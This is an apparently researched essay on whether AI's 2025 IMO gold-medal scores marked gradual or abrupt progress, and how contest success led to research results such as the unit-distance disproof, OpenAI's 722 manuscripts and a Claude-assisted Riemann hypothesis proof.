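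Each test takes ten times as long as the one before, so the whole series spans a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. On this view, AI had been progressing steadily through the series, and the IMO was simply the next test.

The series has no dates, however, so it cannot establish an exponential trend. Its even spacing comes from the choice of tests. If Wei had left out MATH, the series would have had a hundredfold gap, though the models' abilities would have been the same. Progress was exponential only if AI mastered the four tests at roughly equal intervals. The last interval is hard to measure because "mastered" has no agreed meaning. The best models already matched top contestants on the AIME in March 2025, so the step from there to the IMO took at least four months. The length of problem that AI could handle was doubling about every five weeks if that step took four months, and every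 three and a half months or slightly more if it took a year.

The rungs also differ in more than length. The first three require only correct answers, but the fourth requires proofs. In March 2025, models that did very well on the AIME earned almost no points on the American olympiad. The sudden drop suggests that they lacked a separate skill, since longer problems alone would be expected to reduce accuracy gradually. OpenAI said its new training had supplied that skill.

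Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A figure of about 100 minutes is close to what the rules allow, since contestants get 4.5 hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each. Only six contestants solved Problem 6 in 2025, and more time would not have helped nearly all the others without the key idea. AlphaProof had already proved problems at this top level of difficulty in 2024, though it needed translators and three days.

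Wei's series is therefore consistent with a steady exponential, but it is not strong evidence for one. Wei also described the pattern afterwards, and his own earlier forecasts had been far too low, although he was well placed to see the pattern in advance if it had been easy to see.

### The case for gradual, and the case for abrupt

The strongest argument for gradual progress is that every ability the gold-medal scores required had already appeared somewhere by June 2025. AlphaProof had shown that machines could find proofs of very hard problems. Deep Think, writing in prose, had earned about half the marks on an exam of similar difficulty. Public models could find most of the ideas for Problems 1 to 5, as Huang and Yang's loop soon suggested. Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, saw Deep Think's results as "simply realizing this latent potential". The results of 2026 also look more gradual than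 abrupt. In Cline's test, eight models available at the same time scored between 16 and 42 points, with scores spread across most of that range.

The case for abrupt progress is strongest when it rests on overall results. Before July 2025, nobody had announced a medal score by a language model writing prose on a new IMO paper. The best public model earned 13 points on that year's paper, six below the bronze cutoff, and then two other models earned gold-medal scores. General models seem to have skipped bronze and silver. The IMO also gives almost no credit for a proof with a serious gap, even if all the parts are there. Models went from nearly correct proofs to correct ones in a few months, and that step made their proofs usable without an expert rewriting them.

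The first argument concerns ability and the second usefulness, and the evidence for each is fairly good. The case for gradual progress is weakened by the fact that most of its precursors are easier to recognise in hindsight, and the most important, Huang and Yang's loop, came after the contest. In early July 2025 an observer could have known about AlphaProof and Deep Think's 49%, but not that a public model could solve five problems with a checking loop added. The case for an abrupt change is weakened by the IMO taking place only once a year, so a year's progress appears there as a single step even if it was steady.

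On balance, the months before the 2025 contest look like very fast continuous progress. There are intermediate scores in the expected order, and more computing and better checking explain much of the difference between them. A smaller jump inside OpenAI or Google can't be ruled out, such as a new way of rewarding proofs that suddenly worked. Brown's team had brought its ideas together only about six months before the contest. The internal test results that would show whether performance rose steadily or jumped in those months are not public.

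### Early and sudden

Most of the surprise in July 2025 was about the date, because few forecasters had expected gold by 2025. That surprise does not show that progress was abrupt, which depends on how the result compares with earlier results rather than with predictions. Forecasters can fail to anticipate gradual progress, or correctly predict a sudden jump.

A forecast can be badly wrong even when progress is steady. Computer chess improved for decades without any jump equal to more than ten years of progress, but people who thought programs would never beat the world champion were still wrong. The olympiad forecasts changed abruptly even though AI had not. The median forecast date for an AI gold medal moved 14 years closer between July 2021 and July 2022, long before any system came near a medal.

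A development can also break a trend without surprising anyone, as when a shipyard publishes plans for a ship five times the size of any afloat and later launches it.

The gold-medal scores of 2025 came earlier than forecasts from 2022 had suggested, but AI had solved four problems in 2024, so a fifth the next year was plausible. The kind of system that achieved it was more surprising, since even Burnham had thought gold far more likely from AlphaProof than from a language model.

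## Contest problems and research mathematics

The models that scored gold in July 2025 proved statements that people had already proved. The committee that sets the IMO knows that every problem has a short solution using tools that olympiad students learn. A research mathematician chooses the question, may work on it for months, and doesn't know whether an answer exists. It was therefore unclear how far the gold-medal scores reflected an ability to do research, but a good deal of evidence emerged over the next sixteen months.

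### What the contest leaves out

Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that contest mathematics is a little like chess because it has a fixed syllabus, a guaranteed solution to each problem and a large archive of old problems to train on. Research has none of these. Existing methods may not be enough to answer an open question, and the standard axioms of mathematics leave a few questions unanswerable. A technique that settled one problem often fails on the next. Published papers contain the finished proof but not the failed attempts, so they are poor material for training a model to search for proofs.

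Research also takes much longer than solving a contest problem. A project can take years, and one wrong lemma can invalidate everything built on it. It is also hard to tell whether a partial result is progress.

Liu divides research into six stages: discovery (noticing a pattern and proposing a conjecture), problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. The contest tests only problem solving. A committee chooses the questions, coordinators check the answers, and nobody expects a contestant's proof to lead to further work.

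### Daniel Litt's caution

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, argued in July 2025 against reading too much into the gold-medal scores. Willison quotes him as calling the result "immensely impressive" but answering "Obviously not" to whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, was now clearly on the horizon. Litt compared the contestants' hour and a half with the months or years that good research takes. He named five likely obstacles to autonomous research: long context (keeping a large body of work in view), long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

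Litt acknowledged that some or all of these might disappear soon, or might already have disappeared, but he said a gold-medal score didn't show that they had.

He had also made a bet in March 2025, giving Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, odds of 3 to 1 that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Those odds make sense only if he put the chance of AI succeeding below a quarter. In a February 2026 update, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet."

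### Erdős problems: known, minor and new

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left at least a thousand unsolved problems, many with cash prizes. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks which are still open. AI developers began trying their models on these problems because most are short and precise.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager made the first big claim, mistakenly writing that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is useful but isn't a proof. Soon afterwards, Harmonic announced that its prover Aristotle had solved Problem 124 by itself. 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！*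 (2025) says that Aristotle solved a weaker version of the problem, and reports Bloom's view that the proof was short, relatively easy and possibly in the training data.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs of several more Erdős problems, and Aristotle formalized them in Lean. Liu says that mathematicians generally regard these problems as low-hanging fruit. Problem 397 had already appeared on China's 2012 selection test for the IMO. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods. In February, Google's research system Aletheia autonomously solved four open problems in a study of 700. The results up to this point were roughly what contest skill alone might produce, since a long enough list of neglected problems will include a few that are about as hard as olympiad problems.

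A different kind of result came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about pairs of points exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 square grid of points with neighbours one unit apart, for example, has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that however *n* points are arranged, the number of such pairs can't grow much faster than *n*. More exactly, for any exponent above 1, *n* raised to that exponent eventually exceeds the number of pairs. The model used number fields, which are systems of numbers that extend the fractions, to construct arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

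Nine mathematicians verified and explained the proof, and Liu says that many consider it worthy of a top journal. The proof was 18 pages in prose, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof depends on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized. No IMO solution relies on a comparable result.

This result also shows that the one failure of 2025 revealed little about what later models could do. Every AI system had failed to solve Problem 6, which required an arrangement of tiles much better than the obvious one. Ten months later, a newer model found an arrangement of points that specialists had not found in decades.

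### Research questions with known answers

Some tests lie between contests and open research. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose final answers a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the month of the gold-medal scores, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved.

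The two percentages come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the earlier scores, but they can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would mean the model had solved only about 9% of the rest.

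Tier 4 marks only answers, but First Proof, a challenge of February 2026, asked for proofs. Eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. Expert reviewers judged about five of OpenAI's proofs correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. The gold-scoring models had solved five of six contest problems, so their successors did less well on the research lemmas but still solved about half. As in a contest, someone had already chosen each precise question and knew that it had an answer.

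### The 722 manuscripts

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems, all with Lean proofs. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the computing cost as roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, about 9% of the attempts led to a published result. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.

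Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's papers have a Lean proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that a company representative said OpenAI had released about 50% without full verification.

Errors were found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error.

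Independent review so far consists of spot checks. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors.

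The most systematic check came from OSVerify, a program in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. Liu reports that it found a non-trivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Liu helped develop such tools and has an interest in showing that they work, though the experts' confirmation makes the finding more credible. The finding also fits Sutherland's expectation. The manuscripts seem to contain many real results, but not all of the written proofs would have earned 7 out of 7 at the olympiad.

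### The Riemann hypothesis, sixteen months later

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and mathlib certified it a day later, after running several independent proof checkers. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the version of the hypothesis already in mathlib, so a mistranslated statement is unlikely. The proof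 also settles one of the October claims, from OpenAI's model, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This follows from the full hypothesis whether or not the model's own argument is sound.

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, so this was not autonomous research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of linked transformations, and he credits Claude with determining how many the argument needed. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied.

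Still, this success is harder to dismiss as selective than the earlier ones. With the Erdős problems, one could suspect that AI was solving questions that happened to suit it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test long in advance, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a comment Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Litt was right that five contest proofs didn't show that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was near, but his "obviously" suggested a longer wait than the sixteen months it took. People with much more evidence also failed to foresee how soon the proof would come. In October 2026, Terence Tao suggested that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050, and some forecasters had said 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

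### Which obstacles gave way

Litt's comparison of 1.5 hours with months or years uses human time to measure how hard a problem is for a machine. The 722 manuscripts cast doubt on that measure. OpenAI says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, only twice the time a contestant has for one problem, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat this as unverified until outsiders can repeat it. If it is true, the model found in hours what people had not found in years, so it solved many of these problems without long-term planning.

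For longer projects, developers have handled long context and long-term planning partly by organising the work outside the model. Danus, one of the systems Liu describes, imitates a research group.

1. A main agent plans and assigns small problems to several workers, but does no mathematics itself.
2. A worker submits each fact it proves to a verifier that hasn't seen how the worker got there.
3. Accepted facts go into a shared graph that records which facts depend on which. If one turns out to be false, the system removes it and everything that depends on it.
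4. Each worker reads only the facts it needs, so nobody has to keep the whole project in view.

Liu and colleagues tried Danus on a combinatorics problem that another mathematician had just solved but not yet made public. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress on its own. Danus, with seven workers running GPT-5.5, solved it in about five days. It proved 3,157 facts, 499 of which were needed for the final theorem.

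Consistency has improved less. Liu describes a draft proof of another number theory conjecture that passed twelve rounds of checking by three leading models before OSVerify found an error.

Unclear rewards are now a smaller problem for proofs, since Lean or a strict verifier can supply the missing signal, but no comparable signal exists for whether a question is worth asking. Checking proofs can also take much longer than producing them. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (November 2025), Le Duc and Liberti reported that copies of GPT-5 had solved five of that year's IMO problems and almost a third of 66 open conjectures. They warned readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet, because verifying them was taking longer than expected.

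The lack of training data is the hardest obstacle for outsiders to assess, because OpenAI hasn't named the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts.

### From gold to accepted results

How long it took to get from contest gold to research depends on what counts as a research result.

| Result | Date | Months after gold | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problem 728 | January 2026 | 6 | Open, but minor |
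| About half of the First Proof lemmas | February 2026 | 7 | Correct according to expert reviewers, but already proved by people |
| Unit distances | May 2026 | 10 | Verified by nine mathematicians, important and new |
| Riemann hypothesis, with Alpöge | November 2026 | 16 | Certified in Lean, not yet fully understood |

Ten months is the fairest figure, because the unit-distance result was the first that mathematicians would have cared about regardless of who found it. "Accepted" means that outside experts had checked the proof. Journal review takes longer, and the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis.

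The gold-medal scores were a good sign that AI would produce research results, but a poor guide to when, or to whether models would master the contest first. The first reports of perfect IMO scores came in July 2026, two months after the unit-distance result. The ability to write a long prose proof without a gap, which research also requires, probably carried over from 2025. Knowledge of mathematics mattered far more in research than in the contest, and the contest could not show how much of it the models had. A language model's training data already covers the number fields behind the unit-distance result, which a teenage gold medalist usually needs years of study to reach.

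### Solving problems and doing the whole job

Almost all of these successes began with a question that someone had already stated precisely. Liu gives an example involving two conjectures about a polynomial attached to each matroid, a structure that generalizes the idea of independence in geometry and algebra. One is that all the polynomial's roots are real, and the other is that its coefficients follow a certain smooth pattern. An agent called Rethlas, given only the conjecture about the roots, found a counterexample in five hours. It did not generalize the construction or connect it to the other conjecture. Two mathematicians then turned the construction into a method, explained it geometrically, and used it to disprove both conjectures.

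Agents can do more when a person suggests a direction. Two other mathematicians suspected that a problem about networks and a problem about billiards were related. After one of them suggested a shared framework, the successor to Danus, Pharos, wrote a definition that covered both problems in an hour or less. The mathematicians contributed the idea that such a framework might exist. In September 2026, Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, still listed intuition, theory building and finding the right questions among the things that models struggle with.

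AI systems are also weak at explaining their results. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the 722 manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. The Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but said that nobody fully understands it yet. Mathematicians value a research proof largely for the ideas that others can take from it, whereas a contest solution only has to satisfy the graders.

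It is less certain that humans still choose the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems in OpenAI's release were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at the company, had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.
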